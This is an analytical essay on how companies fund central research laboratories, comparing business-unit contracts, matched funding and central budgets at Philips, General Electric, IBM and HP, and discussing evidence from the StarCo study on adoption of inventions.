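Contracts often build on research that someone other than the business unit has already paid for. In 1987 P. Kramer, who co-ordinated Philips research, designed a forerunner of the contracts called the Transfer Project. It accepted only sizeable topics that a business unit wanted and that researchers had already shown to be technically feasible. A laboratory without central funding would struggle to bring an idea to that stage.

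Next, the researchers have to sell the proposal. At General Electric, they presented their plans directly to unit managers. Philips appointed co-ordinators in the laboratory and chief technology officers in the units to negotiate the topics. These officers had much the same job as Rothschild's Chief Scientists. Several had once worked in the laboratory and knew what it could offer. Price was the main difficulty, but the units also disputed which research they should have to pay for. The domestic appliances unit, for example, wanted to be exempt from paying for exploratory research.

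The two sides then signed an agreement. For a Transfer Project, it listed the goal, specifications, schedule and milestones, project leader, names of the people involved, and initial marketing and business plans. The business plan mattered for adoption because the unit had to think, while the research was still going on, about how it would use the result. Philips had outlined 72 Transfer Projects by 1988, but many had no marketing or business plan, and most of those on a list from that year had started before anyone signed.

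Philips had seen what could happen without a firm agreement. In the 1980s the laboratory and Elcoma worked together on the Mega project to develop advanced memory chips. Elcoma's top managers did not want the project, although the managers of its chip business and the board did. Nobody at Elcoma had decided what the chips were for or set clear production targets, and its staff tended to blame the laboratory for problems. The project eventually collapsed. R. P. Kramer, who led it, thought the laboratory's culture was also unsuited to this kind of industrial work.

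Once work is under way, the unit can check it against the milestones. The larger decision, whether to keep funding the work, comes with the next budget. The Philips board met the laboratory's managers every year to review the past year and discuss plans and money for the next (Philips Research, 1997). If contracts are also annual, a four-year project will need three renewals, perhaps from a new unit manager who never wanted it. Kobe and Völker recommend two- or three-year contracts to keep a laboratory's workload steady, and under these the same project would need only one renewal.

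*Managing Customer Oriented Research*, which draws on more than 200 interviews in 62 companies, lists giving up a project at the end as one of the five main dilemmas of such research. P. Kramer used to say that researchers held on to their projects because they always wanted to improve them further. He meant the signed document to "freeze" the work so that they would concentrate on the handover. People as well as results often moved to the business units. Scientists stayed at the Philips laboratory for about seven years on average, and many then took jobs in the units.

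When a contract ends, the laboratory still has to pay its specialists, and it can't demand a guaranteed amount of work from the units, as Kobe and Völker point out. The researchers can look for another contract, join a centrally funded project, move to a unit or leave the company. How easily they find other work depends on their training. The Philips committee of 1979 doubted that scientists who worked on components could switch to research for other units. The laboratory can also lose a customer, as when Philips sold its defence unit to the French company Thomson in 1989.

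### Research that several units could use

Contracts work worst for research that would benefit several units. In the earlier example, the project costs $3 million and is worth $2 million to each of units A, B and C, so no unit would pay for it alone.

The units could split the cost at $1 million each, and each would gain more than it paid. But a unit may be able to use the result without paying. In the table, the units that pay are assumed to split the cost equally.

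| Units that pay | Net gain of each payer | Gain of each unit that doesn't pay | Net gain of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | $1m | – | $3m |
| Two | $0.5m | $2m | $3m |
| One | –$1m | $2m | $3m |
| None | – | $0 | $0 |

Suppose C's manager expects A and B to go ahead. If C refuses to pay, A and B still have a reason to continue, and C gains $2 million instead of $1 million. But the managers of A and B can reason in the same way, and if two units refuse, the third will not pay alone. Each manager does best by being the only one who refuses, so each has a reason to wait and to say that the project is of little use to their unit, which the others can't easily check. The dispute that held up biosensor research at Roche fits this pattern, although the division managers may also have honestly disagreed about what the work was worth.

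Headquarters could forbid C from using a result it had not helped pay for, which would give C a reason to pay. If C still refused, the company would lose a $2 million benefit that costs nothing extra to provide, and its net gain would fall from $3 million to $1 million.

Units might duplicate a more valuable project. If the result were worth $4 million to each unit, all three might commission their own version, and the company would spend $9 million instead of $3 million.

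General Electric required every unit to contribute, but that rule only partly helps. Suppose A has to spend $3 million at the laboratory anyway and can choose between the shared project and one worth $3.5 million to A and nothing to anyone else. A's manager will pick the private project, and the company will gain $0.5 million instead of $3 million.

At Philips, disputes over costs and profits never stopped business units from sharing knowledge, according to the technology magazine Bits&Chips. A new design for an analogue-to-digital converter could end up in measuring instruments, medical equipment and mobile phone masts. This sharing is an advantage of having one laboratory, but it concerns results that already exist. A manager who expects to get a result for free has less reason to help pay for it.

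Kobe and Völker think a central laboratory can reduce the problem, because it deals with every unit repeatedly and learns what each one needs. They also recommend a committee, such as those at Siemens and the Swiss engineering company Sulzer, to find and start projects that span several units. They mainly advise matching the funding to the project.

| Who could use the result | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
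|---|---|---|---|
| One existing unit | Contract | Contract | Headquarters pays |
| Several existing units | Assessment, or a direct charge to the units concerned | Assessment, in consultation with the units | Headquarters pays |
| A new business | Headquarters pays | Headquarters pays | Headquarters pays |

The carmaker DaimlerChrysler, one of the companies studied, defined short term as under five years and long term as over ten. Under this scheme, an ordinary contract with one unit suits only two of the nine kinds of project. Those two may be the most common, so the scheme doesn't imply that contracts should supply two-ninths of the money.

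### How far the shift went

According to Kobe and Völker's review, studies from around 1980 mostly found that companies paid for central research by assessment. A study from 1990 found contracts to be far more important. De Vries reports that Siemens introduced them in the following decade. *The changing role of U.S. corporate research labs* (1994) found that almost every American company was following a different strategy, but that managers everywhere were trying to tie research more closely to the rest of the company.

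Kobe and Völker saw a general trend towards contracts in their study, published in 2001. ABB, for instance, had once paid for all its central research by assessment. The 11 companies in the study with central research still differed widely in how they funded it.

| Company | Share of central research budget from contracts |
|---|---|
| BASF | 85% |
| Nokia | about 67% |
| ABB | about 60% |
| Sulzer | about 50% |
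| Siemens | 40% |
| Bosch | 30% |
| IBM | 25% |
| Sony | 20% |
| DaimlerChrysler | 10% |
| Heidelberger Druckmaschinen | 10% |
| Hoechst | about 5% |

The median is 30%. Kobe and Völker selected these companies as case studies, so the figure is weak evidence about large companies in general, but it shows that contracts had not replaced central corporate funding everywhere.

Counting contracts also misses companies that gave up central research. Anderson and Butler found that Texas Instruments closed its central laboratory in 1997 and that Honeywell placed its laboratories under its divisions in the late 1990s. Their units gained influence over research without buying it from a central laboratory. Complete decentralization was only one of five scenarios in a 1998 forecast by the Industrial Research Institute, an association of large American companies. Bean recounts that the forecast's author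 expected a mixture of all five.

*Corporate Research Laboratory and Corporate Business Development Group*, a section of *The PDMA Handbook of New Product Development*, gives a much higher figure. It states that most companies raised the business-unit share of funding from 30–50% to as much as 70–80% in connection with reorganizations in the late 1990s. The handbook took these numbers word for word from page 25 of a 2003 article by Glass and colleagues. The passage does not state how many companies the numbers cover or how the shares were measured.

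The original wording is "up to" 70–80%, which makes this the top of the range, not an average. It also refers to funding "focused" on the business units, which could include central money that a laboratory spends on the units' problems. Among Kobe and Völker's 11 companies, only BASF was above 70%. General Electric under Robb fits the range, and Philips came close to it.

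## Matched and split funding: IBM and Hewlett-Packard

General Electric and Philips made their laboratories win most of their funding from business units. IBM asked its units for a smaller share and added central money to whatever they paid. Hewlett-Packard (HP) seems to have kept funding HP Labs from the corporate budget, and its divisions influenced the work in other ways.

### IBM's Joint Programs

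Until the 1970s, IBM's research division got all its money from headquarters and had few formal ties with the rest of the company, according to Frederich and Andrews in *Innovation*. IBM had modelled the division on Bell Labs and thought some isolation was good for researchers. When the product divisions ran into difficulties, they began to object to supporting research that brought them no immediate benefit, and IBM set up "Joint Programs" in response. Headquarters now supplied only part of the laboratory's budget, and the rest had to come from the product groups, which IBM came to call brands.

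Every year each brand sets aside part of its budget for a Joint Program with IBM Research, which matches the money dollar for dollar. Frederich and Andrews say this appeals to the brands because they get more people working on their products and pay only half the cost.

IBM's brands chose the work jointly with the research division. Physics Today's *IBM Cuts Research in Physical Sciences at Yorktown Heights and Almaden* (1993) describes a joint program as one whose goals are set by agreement between the research division and the development and manufacturing staff. At General Electric after 1986, by contrast, a business unit could decide for itself what its money funded.

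Under the programs, brand employees also worked in the research laboratories and sometimes directed projects there, while researchers often moved their offices to a factory or development site. IBM could call in a researcher to help if a product had quality problems or a customer had trouble with something the researcher had worked on. Frederich and Andrews write that many researchers often stayed in hotels near IBM's sites in Burlington, Poughkeepsie and Endicott.

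In the early 1990s IBM added a program, Services, Applications and Solutions (SAS), in which researchers worked directly with IBM's customers on problems that no existing product solved. MIT Technology Review's *Into the Big Blue Yonder*, a profile of the laboratory from about 1999, credits the program to James McGroddy, who ran IBM Research from 1989 and wanted the division to pay more attention to the company's profits. The profile dates the program to spring 1992, while Frederich and Andrews date it to 1993. The earlier date seems more likely, because the profile gives the season and places the program about a year before a new chief executive arrived in April 1993.

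SAS brought in revenue and gave the laboratory a source of topics outside the brands. The "First-of-a-Kind" program, which paired researchers with selected customers, followed in 1996 (Spector, 2003, *IBM Research*). By 2003 IBM had organized all its research into five areas that corresponded to its main business units, and about half of the laboratory's technical staff worked in one of them, Services and Software.

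### When IBM's units began to pay

Other accounts seem to contradict this history. Henry Chesbrough wrote in *Old Dogs Can Learn New Tricks*, a 2001 MIT Technology Review column, that a decade earlier IBM had essentially funded research through a "tax" on its business units. Much of the budget still came from headquarters in 2001, but a "significant and growing percentage" came directly from the units. In eWeek's *IBMs R&D Work as One*, Paul Horn, who became research director in 1996, called IBM's research centrally funded. *Assessing the Value of Research at IBM* (Jasinski, 1998) describes a budget that the laboratory negotiated each year with corporate headquarters, and does not mention a match.

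Simple arithmetic resolves part of the disagreement. Suppose the units pay a share *u* of the laboratory's budget and headquarters matches it one for one. The units' money and the match can't exceed the whole budget, so *u* is at most one half. Headquarters supplies the remaining 1 − *u*, including the match, so the laboratory always gets at least half its money centrally, even if every project is a joint one. Horn could reasonably call such a laboratory centrally funded.

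In Kobe and Völker's study, IBM Research got 25% of its budget from contracts with business units. If headquarters matched all of that, joint work took up half the budget and headquarters paid for the other half alone. This is an estimate, because headquarters may not have matched some of the contracts.

The starting date of Joint Programs is harder to establish. Praveen Chaudhari, a former vice president of the research division, told Physics Today in 1993 that many joint programs had started in the previous ten years. He credited McGroddy with inspiring the idea while Ralph Gomory was head of research. Gomory already held that job in 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Joel Birnbaum Part Two* (2014), an interview with a computer scientist who worked for him before moving to HP. So Joint Programs could have begun in the 1970s, as Frederich and Andrews write,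 and become common in the 1980s.

The early programs may also have involved little money. Chaudhari describes only agreement on goals, and Philips considered such agreements in 1979 with the board still paying. On C2 Wiki's *Yorktown Heights In The Good Old Days*, a former researcher recalls having to find funding outside the division for all their work from about 1989, which suggests that money had become important by the end of the 1980s. One person's memory is weak evidence, but it fits a gradual change better than a sudden switch from a tax to unit funding in the early 1990s.

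Most likely, headquarters paid for most of IBM's research throughout, joint work with the product groups spread during the 1980s, and the units' direct share of the funding grew in the 1990s.

### The $3 million project with a match

Matching is meant to correct the main fault of business-unit contracts. In the earlier example, no unit would pay $3 million alone for a project worth $2 million to each of the three units. With a one-for-one match, unit A would pay only $1.5 million and would have a reason to buy the project even if B and C refused to contribute.

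Now suppose another $3 million project is worth $2 million to A and nothing to anyone else. A again pays $1.5 million for a $2 million benefit, so A's manager has the same reason to buy it. But the company spends $3 million to gain $2 million, and loses $1 million. Without the match, A would have turned the project down.

The table adds a project that is worth a modest $1.2 million to each unit.

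| Project costing $3m | Worth to A | Worth to the company | A's gain if it pays $1.5m | Company's gain if the work is done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very useful to all three units | $2m | $6m | $0.5m | $3m |
| Useful only to A | $2m | $2m | $0.5m | –$1m |
| Modestly useful to all three units | $1.2m | $3.6m | –$0.3m | $0.6m |

No unit will buy the modestly useful project alone, even at half price. The match still helps, because any two units could now share the $1.5 million and each gain more than it pays. Without the match, all three would have to agree.

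The right size of the match depends on how much of the benefit goes to other units. Call the cost of a project C, its value to the unit that buys it v, and its value to the whole company V. If the unit pays a fraction s of the cost, it will buy when

v > sC,

while the company gains when

V > C.

The two conditions agree when the unit's share of the cost equals its share of the benefit (s = v/V). For the project that is very useful to all three units, A gets a third of the benefit, so it should pay $1 million and headquarters should add $2 million. For the project useful only to A, headquarters should add nothing. A one-for-one match is exactly right only when half the benefit goes to other units.

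A company can't apply this rule precisely, because it would have to know each project's value to every unit, which the units have reasons to misstate. It could still set two or three matching rates. A project that several units requested might get a generous match, and an improvement to one unit's product might get none. IBM's rule, as Frederich and Andrews describe it, gave every brand the same rate.

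A uniform match can also pay for work that would have happened anyway. Suppose A planned to spend $3 million of its own money on engineers to improve a product. If it moves the job to the laboratory, it saves $1.5 million, and the company spends $1.5 million of central money without getting any additional work. This risk is greatest when a unit treats the laboratory as cheap extra staff, which is close to how Frederich and Andrews explain the brands' interest.

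### Where the matching money comes from

Units ultimately supply the central money too, which can weaken the incentive. Suppose headquarters raises its $1.5 million match for the $3 million project through an extra assessment on the units in proportion to revenue. A, with half of the company's revenue, would pay $1.5 million directly and $0.75 million through the assessment. A declines because this total of $2.25 million exceeds its $2 million benefit. C, with a fifth of the revenue, would pay only $1.8 million in total and would still buy. If headquarters instead fixes the assessment before the units choose their projects, A has already paid its share of the matching fund, so only the $1.5 million direct payment affects its decision.

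At IBM the research division provided the match, which creates a different problem. Suppose headquarters gives the $20 million laboratory from the earlier example $15 million a year, and the laboratory must use that money to match the units' contributions.

| Units contribute | Laboratory's match | Joint work | Central money left for other research | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $15m | $15m |
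| $5m | $5m | $10m | $10m | $20m |
| $10m | $10m | $20m | $5m | $25m |
| $15m | $15m | $30m | $0 | $30m |

The more money the laboratory attracts from the units, the less it can spend on independent research. Its total budget doubles from the top row to the bottom one, while its independent research disappears. Someone who saw only the total would think research was flourishing. Headquarters can protect independent research by capping the match or paying it from a separate fund.

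The same arrangement helps when a unit pulls out, because the laboratory keeps its own half of the money and can move some of the specialists to other projects. If that half came from a separate fund at headquarters, the laboratory would lose both halves.

### Joint work on declining products

Chaudhari thought the joint programs had served IBM "very well", with a few recent exceptions. In those cases, the research division had not fully foreseen a fall in demand for a product or technology. Physics Today gives the examples of research on bipolar transistors at IBM's plant in East Fishkill, New York, and research on chip packaging. Both supported the mainframes on which IBM had long depended, but customers were turning to smaller machines.

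Bipolar transistors were fast but used a lot of power. Some people thought IBM's commitment to them had slowed its adoption of CMOS, a lower-power chip technology, for the logic chips in its computers. They argued that this delay was one reason IBM lost its lead in reduced instruction set computing (RISC), a simpler and faster processor design that its own researchers had pioneered.

A brand that sells mainframes will naturally put its money into better mainframes, and matching funds double the effect of that choice. But the joint programs were probably not the main cause of the problem, since IBM's top management was just as committed to mainframes and might have directed central money to the same work. IBM also made the opposite mistake of investing too early, when its research division helped build an expensive X-ray source for a later generation of chipmaking technology.

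McGroddy disputed the view that his researchers had only told management what it wanted to hear. He said that in RISC, databases, parallel processing and other fields, they had disagreed with the rest of the company and eventually changed its course.

### How HP paid for its laboratory

HP consisted of many small divisions, each with its own marketing, manufacturing and R&D. In the Computer History Museum interview, Birnbaum recalls that HP would usually split a division when it reached about 1,000 people or $100 million. His interviewer, Chuck House, had 91 division R&D managers nominally reporting to him around the time Birnbaum arrived, in about 1980. House thought none of the divisions was large enough to do research, which HP Labs did for them.

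Birnbaum remembers a rule of thumb that HP Labs accounted for about a tenth of HP's R&D spending, which was about 10% of revenue and sometimes as much as 12%. HP Labs therefore took 1.0–1.2% of revenue, close to the share Philips spent on central research in the late 1970s. It had fewer than 500 people, perhaps 350 of them researchers.

Birnbaum does not say whose accounts the money came from, and we can't infer it from a rule about size, but he is clearer about who made the decisions. He inherited about 25 small computing projects, ended them all, and hired some 250 people in a little under two years. He mentions no division having to approve any of this. He also visited nearly every division's laboratory, and the computer divisions told him that HP Labs was irrelevant and "a total waste of money", so they probably would not have chosen to buy research from it.

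The evidence therefore suggests that HP Labs was funded centrally, with influence from the divisions. It did not have matched funding, and nothing in Birnbaum's account indicates that divisions paid for individual projects. In a mid-2000s report on the laboratory in The Independent, the industry analyst Andy Butler still distinguished the product divisions' R&D spending from the work done in HP's labs, which he called "an autonomous organisation".

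The divisions influenced HP Labs mainly through staff transfers. Researchers often moved to a division along with their technology, and marketing or manufacturing staff sometimes moved to the laboratory. About a third of the senior managers in the measuring-instrument divisions had started at HP Labs. The computer divisions condemned the laboratory, but the instrument divisions praised it warmly, and many of their products had begun there.

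The instrument and computer divisions dealt with the same laboratory, apparently under the same funding arrangement, so something else must explain most of the difference between them. Birnbaum points out that the instrument divisions led their markets and could wait an extra year for a better product, whereas a computer maker that missed one generation of technology might be nearly out of business. Personal relations also mattered, because the laboratory's computer researchers looked down on the divisions' engineers, who resented it.

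### Central research without a business to receive it

Central money let HP Labs work on ideas that no single division would have commissioned. In the 1990s Birnbaum promoted a plan to combine HP's strengths in measurement, computing and communication in products such as remote medical systems. About half a dozen of these products were ready for further development, but each needed people from both the instrument and the computer businesses.

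Around 1997 HP's executive committee turned the plan down. Rick Belluzzo, who ran the computer business, said he couldn't spare anyone for a medical venture that would take four years to break even. Ned Barnholt, head of the instrument business, liked the idea but would take part only if the computers came from HP. Birnbaum recalls that everyone else voted no. He wrote the plan, so he is not a neutral witness, but Belluzzo's reason is a familiar one. Central funding had solved the spillover problem for the research, but the problem returned when the divisions had to pay for development.

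Donald Norman, who left HP Labs in frustration in 1998, said in the Los Angeles Times' *HP, Aiming to Regain Innovative Edge, Goes Back to Drawing Board* that an occasional $100 million gamble made sense for a company of HP's size, but that no small division could afford one. Matching funds would not have helped much, because the division would still have had to pay $50 million.

### HP's large projects of 2008

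In August 2007 HP hired Prith Banerjee to reorganize the laboratory, which had about 150 projects. Banerjee complained in Fortune's *Turning an idea farm into a hit factory* (2007) that none of them got enough resources to have much effect. HP planned to cut the number to about 30. Banerjee borrowed the funding model from venture capital firms, which invest in young companies in stages. HP would stop funding projects that missed their benchmarks.

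HP announced the new arrangement in March 2008. According to Datamation, an internal review board of leading technologists and researchers would help choose "20 or 30 big bets". HP also set up a Technology Transfer Office to pass results to the company's business groups, license them to other firms or offer them to venture capital investors, so results that no HP business wanted could now officially go elsewhere.

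The reorganization concentrated the budget on fewer projects more than it changed who supplied the money. HP said in 2009 that it spent about $150 million a year on the laboratory, out of $3.5 billion on all R&D. Spread evenly, the laboratory's budget would provide $1 million a year for each of 150 projects, or $5 million for each of 30. The laboratory's share of R&D spending had fallen to about 4%, from the 10% that Birnbaum remembered. Its budget had also fallen from about 1% of HP's revenue to little more than 0.1%, with revenue now at $118 billion.

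Accounts differ on how the change affected long-term research. Banerjee told Datamation that only about 10% of the laboratory's work had been "blue sky" research in completely new territory, and that HP planned to raise this to a third. But some years later, IEEE Spectrum's *Hewlett-Packard Splits Again* reported that the laboratory now concentrated on supporting existing businesses, with much tighter ties between its teams and the business groups. Birnbaum, by then long retired, said in 2014 that the laboratory's researchers were working "by mandate" with product divisions on projects of two or three years, though he had not visited for a couple of years and had disagreed with much of HP's strategy. Still, the retrospective accounts agree with each other, and the increase to a third was only a plan. HP (2015) reported that about 10% of its laboratory investment went to fundamental research.

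HP's case shows that a laboratory can move towards its business units without taking their money. Headquarters can simply tell it to.

### Choosing the topics

A company that mixes central and unit money has to decide who picks the topics for each part. In IBM's joint programs, the two sides agreed on goals. Some research managers also served as the laboratory's contact for a particular business, according to a 2001 column in MIT Technology Review. When that business had a problem, the manager looked for someone in the research division who could solve it, so the unit could get help without knowing which specialist it needed.

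Companies differ in how much freedom they give researchers over centrally funded work. In Fortune's *Re-engineering HP Labs* (2008), Banerjee contrasted HP and Intel, which steered research towards company goals, with Microsoft, whose researchers worked from the bottom up without set themes. IBM took a middle course in the 1990s. One of its R&D managers told Anderson and Butler that every researcher needed a "story" about how the work might one day matter to IBM. The benefit could be very distant, as with Charles Bennett's work on quantum computing, but IBM forced out researchers without a convincing story.

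Kobe and Völker recommend a committee for projects that span several units. Birnbaum's experience suggests that such a committee needs someone with the power to decide. For nearly a year he chaired a group of HP managers who were supposed to decide which technologies the company's computer businesses would share. The members were equals and Birnbaum had no authority over them, and they could not even agree on a short list of programming languages. Disputes went up to the executive committee, whose members often knew less about the subject. The group dealt with development, where more jobs and sales were at stake than in research, but the managers of units A, B and C would have the same difficulty dividing a matching fund.

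Someone must also be able to stop projects. A business unit can let its contribution lapse, but a centrally funded project has no customer who can withdraw the money. Jasinski told a workshop that IBM had found it fairly easy to end a superconducting computer project with 50 to 100 people, because the cost was high and the prospects were fading. A project with one or two researchers was much harder to stop because it cost little, and the outcome depended on "management judgment and employee persistence". McGroddy (1998), in *VCAT 1998 Congressional Testimony*, told the US Congress that research managers need ways to stop even good work, since otherwise there is no money for outstanding work.

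### Protecting exploratory research

The figures that companies give for exploratory research are sometimes ceilings rather than protected minimums. In 1993 McGroddy told IBM's researchers that "disconnected" research, meaning basic research unrelated to IBM's products, would get no more than 3% of research spending. This limit would have allowed a laboratory to spend nothing on such work.

A minimum share of the budget gives more protection, but the amount may be too small. At 10%, the $20 million laboratory would have $2 million a year for exploratory work, less than the cost of the single $3 million project in the example. Some companies reserve time instead. Interviewees at 3M, Corning, Kodak and Agilent, a company formed from HP's instrument business, told Anderson and Butler of rules that let scientists spend 10% or 15% of their time on projects the company did not review. At 10%, each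 scientist gets about half a day a week, which is enough to try out an idea, but a project that needs four people full-time would use up the reserved time of 40 scientists.

Exploratory work also needs its own standard of success. Jasinski describes how IBM assessed its research in the late 1990s. The laboratory surveyed the parts of the company it worked with, and judged short-term projects by whether they delivered what they had promised a named customer. It judged exploratory work separately, by its scientific importance or its effect on IBM, and could raise the rating years later if a result proved more important than it first seemed. The overall assessment affected employees' bonuses but did not directly determine the next year's budget, so one poor year in exploratory research would not automatically lead to a cut.

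Critics thought IBM still protected too little curiosity-driven research. Jerry Woodall, a former IBM researcher who was by then a professor at Yale, told MIT Technology Review that managers had virtually eliminated such work outside current business needs, and compared it to seed corn. IBM responded by citing Bernard Meyerson, whose silicon-germanium chips it expected to bring in $1 billion of sales in 2001. But his project had survived only because he and a few sympathetic managers carried on with borrowed equipment after IBM officially dropped that line of research.

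## Does business-unit funding raise adoption?

A research result can reach the market without any business unit having ordered it, as IBM's silicon-germanium chips did. Business-unit funding is therefore not necessary for adoption, but the case for it requires only that a company use more of its laboratory's results when the units pay. There are three reasons to expect this. They are easy to confuse because a contract usually involves all three, but a company could get the benefit of each without moving the research budget to the units.

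### Choice, readiness and learning

One reason is that the unit chooses the project. Unit managers know their own customers and plans, so they will tend to pick work they can use. Having to pay for the next project may also make them more critical. For *Metrics to Evaluate R&D Groups*, Zettelmeyer and Hauser (1995) interviewed 43 managers and researchers at ten organizations, including Bell Labs, Bosch and the US Army. Some of them worried that people who rate research at no cost to themselves give nearly everything a high mark. One interviewee, however, thought units judged the most exploratory research better when they didn't have to pay for it.

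A business unit that pays for research may also have people ready to take over the result. A Lockheed Martin physicist told Anderson and Butler that a company gets little from funding university research unless it has "a shadow program inside", with its own people working on the subject. The same is probably true of a business unit that funds its company's laboratory. At Philips, the components unit Elcoma had too few development staff to take on all the research meant for it.

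The third reason is that researchers who work under contract learn what the unit needs. One person Zettelmeyer and Hauser interviewed said that customers know the direction but lack the expertise, while researchers have the expertise but lack the direction.

| Possible reason | Evidence that would support it | How to get the same benefit with central money |
|---|---|---|
| The unit chooses the topic | Adoption stays high when a unit chooses and headquarters pays | Signed agreements with the board paying, as Philips considered in 1979 |
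| The unit has people ready | Adoption falls when a unit reassigns the staff who were going to receive the result | Headquarters also pays for the receiving staff |
| Researchers learn what the unit needs | Units also use more of the same researchers' centrally funded work, even after the contract ends | Staff transfers, as at HP |

If adoption fell when headquarters took over the bill and nothing else changed, payment itself would matter.

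### A company that centralized its development

The most detailed figures come from a company that moved in the opposite direction, towards central control. Yang and colleagues studied a large technology company, anonymized as StarCo, that spent more than 10% of its revenue on R&D and had more than 30,000 R&D employees at its peak. For years, a central laboratory did StarCo's long-term research while the business units ran their own development. In the mid-2000s the company moved most of the development into a new central unit, which was meant to build technologies that several product lines could share. The business units kept mainly the work specific to one product. Hardly any of the inventors changed location.

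StarCo recorded every invention its employees submitted, including those it chose not to patent. The study covers more than 12,000 inventions by development staff, from four years before the reorganization to four years after. About two-thirds came from the groups that StarCo centralized, and the rest from the groups that stayed in the business units. StarCo filed patent applications for about 29% of the inventions. For these, the records also show whether the invention was implemented, which Yang and colleagues define as being used in a company product or becoming part of an essential industry standard. About 23% of the filed inventions were implemented.

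In the centralized group, the share of filed inventions that StarCo implemented fell from 24.7% to 22.0%, while in the comparison group it rose from 21.9% to 22.6%. The centralized group's share therefore fell by 3.4 percentage points relative to the comparison group's.

These averages could mislead if the two groups worked on different things, so Yang and colleagues adjusted for technology, year, team size and other features of each invention. They also made two narrower comparisons. One matched inventions from the two groups by technology, year, team size and whether they came from an official project. The other included only hardware components from the centralized group, because a former head of StarCo's patent department considered that work very similar to what the units still did.

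StarCo also recorded implementation only for inventions it tried to patent. If one group filed weaker inventions than the other, its implementation rate would be lower for that reason alone. The study corrects for this with two facts about the in-house experts who decided what to patent: how many other inventions they had to assess at the time, and how often they filled in optional comment boxes. Busy experts recommended fewer applications. The correction works only if these facts affect an invention's chance of a patent application but are otherwise unrelated to its usefulness.

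| Inventions compared | Change in implementation, uncorrected (standard error) | Corrected for patent filing (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All | –3.6 points (2.9) | –7.1 points (3.0) |
| Matched | –9.1 points (4.5) | –13.5 points (4.6) |
| Hardware components | –9.9 points (4.4) | –14.1 points (4.5) |

The headline fall of 7 to 14 points is the corrected estimate. Without the correction, the estimate for all inventions is too imprecise to rule out no effect, but the two narrower comparisons, which are better, still show falls of 9 to 10 points. Counting industry standards may also make the fall look smaller, because the central unit produced relatively more inventions meant for standards. When Yang and colleagues excluded standard-essential patents, the corrected fall for all inventions was 6.7 points. The correction barely changes that figure, since the estimated link between filing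 and implementation is close to zero. A real fall in use therefore seems likely, although its size is uncertain.

### What StarCo gained

StarCo had centralized development partly to stop its business units from solving the same problem several times. The former head of its patent department said that each project had been developing "its own Lego blocks". Yang and colleagues measured duplication by comparing the words in each invention's title with those in all earlier titles. Similarity stayed almost level in the centralized group and rose in the comparison group. After adjustments, similarity in the centralized group fell relative to the comparison group by 9% of the average for all inventions and by 19% for the hardware sample. Titles are a crude measure, but the patent experts' notes also show that they became relatively less likely to find that an earlier StarCo invention ruled out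 a patent.

With less duplication, a larger share of the centralized group's inventions qualified for a patent application than would have otherwise. The share the experts recommended filing fell from 40.5% before the reorganization to 25.9% afterwards, but the comparison group's share fell further, from 35.9% to 17.5%. Multiplying these rates by the implementation rates gives the share of all submitted inventions that StarCo both filed and implemented.

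| Group | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 10.0% | 5.7% | 4.3 points |
| Comparison | 7.9% | 4.0% | 3.9 points |

By this rough measure, the two groups did about equally badly. The calculation omits the study's adjustments, and StarCo may have used inventions it never tried to patent. Still, the result suggests that the central unit's disadvantage was in getting patented inventions into products, and that the unit may have produced at least as many useful inventions per submission.

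The implementation measure also leaves out the main benefit StarCo wanted. An invention counts once if at least one product uses it, so a component shared by five product lines counts the same as a component used in one. A company could accept a lower adoption rate if each adopted invention served more units.

### From StarCo to research budgets

StarCo's experience is only indirect evidence about who should pay for research, because its central research laboratory existed before and after the reorganization and the study deals with development, which is much closer to a finished product. A business unit can tell fairly easily whether it wants a component that will be ready in about a year, but it may be a much worse judge of research that will take the five to ten years typical of StarCo's central laboratory.

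The reorganization also changed who directed the developers. Their budget probably moved to headquarters at the same time, and if it did, the study cannot separate the effect of the new funding source from the effect of the new management. A company that kept its developers under the business units but paid them centrally might have had a different result.

StarCo tended to centralize work on general technologies and leave product-specific work in the units, so the groups were not chosen at random. The reorganization may also have affected the comparison group, by letting the remaining developers concentrate on their own unit's products. In the matched sample, the estimated probability of implementation fell from 24.4% to 19.9% for the centralized group and rose from 15.3% to 21.5% for the comparison group. More than half of the 10.7-point difference between these changes came from the comparison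 group's improvement. If the reorganization caused that improvement, StarCo as a whole lost less than the difference suggests.

A retitled version, the conference paper *Corporate Innovation and the Organizational Structure of Development* (Yang, Criscuolo and Silverman, 2023), has the same two main findings.

In the study, implementation fell much more for technologies that end users could see, such as user interfaces, than for other technologies, where the drop was small and statistically uncertain. Visible features depend heavily on what customers want, so this pattern fits the explanations based on choice and learning. A shortage of staff to receive the results would presumably have affected hidden technologies as well. StarCo's executives described a similar problem. The former patent head said that the new structure "disconnected us from the client", and the head of a research group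 recalled features that no product ended up using.

Little evidence suggests that centralization also delayed the inventions that StarCo did use. The centralized group's inventions took 109 days longer to reach a product than the comparison group's before the reorganization, and 122 days longer afterwards, in a process that took about three to five years. Neither difference is statistically significant.

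### What managers and researchers report

Interviews cover research more directly than the StarCo study, but they rarely show how many results a company used. Under General Electric's contracts, for example, researchers visited the business units far more often and worked on problems that mattered to the units. This is good evidence that researchers learned more about the units' needs, but weaker evidence of adoption, since a relevant project can still fail or arrive too late.

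At some of the organizations that Zettelmeyer and Hauser visited, business units could buy research elsewhere if the company's own laboratory didn't meet their needs. At another, development and marketing staff negotiated a binding contract. But none of the ten ran R&D purely as a profit centre that had to fund itself from what it sold. The interviewees also thought that to be intelligent customers, units needed managers with technical expertise, who were rare. One organization trained staff by moving them between its laboratory and its units.

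Companies with jointly funded projects often add someone to manage the relationship between the laboratory and the business unit. The PDMA Handbook of New Product Development describes a relationship manager who reports to the head of the laboratory and helps the two sides work together. The need for this role suggests that paying for research is not enough to make business units use the results.

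In *Funding central research*, Buderi (2000) compared HP, IBM, the Japanese electronics company NEC and Siemens, and concluded that success depended less on the funding model than on the programs and policies around it. IBM's research director, Paul Horn, described such policies at a 2003 event covered by eWeek. He said that people at the company's main laboratory had to be ready to join a development team, "not just a research team", and that mixed teams of researchers and product staff defined, built and tested new technology together.

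According to the textbook *Managing Research, Development, and Innovation*, Cohen and colleagues examined 18 IBM projects in 1979, some of which had reached the market and some of which had failed to. They ranked the factors that affected technology transfer and put technical understanding first, meaning that researchers had to understand the main technology fully before passing it on. A business-unit contract does not help meet that condition if the research is not ready.

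### Birnbaum at IBM and HP

Joel Birnbaum became head of computer science at IBM's main laboratory in 1975 and moved to HP around 1980, partly because IBM used so little of his group's work. Central money probably paid for most research at both companies then, but Birnbaum told the Computer History Museum that he found it much easier to get results into use at HP.

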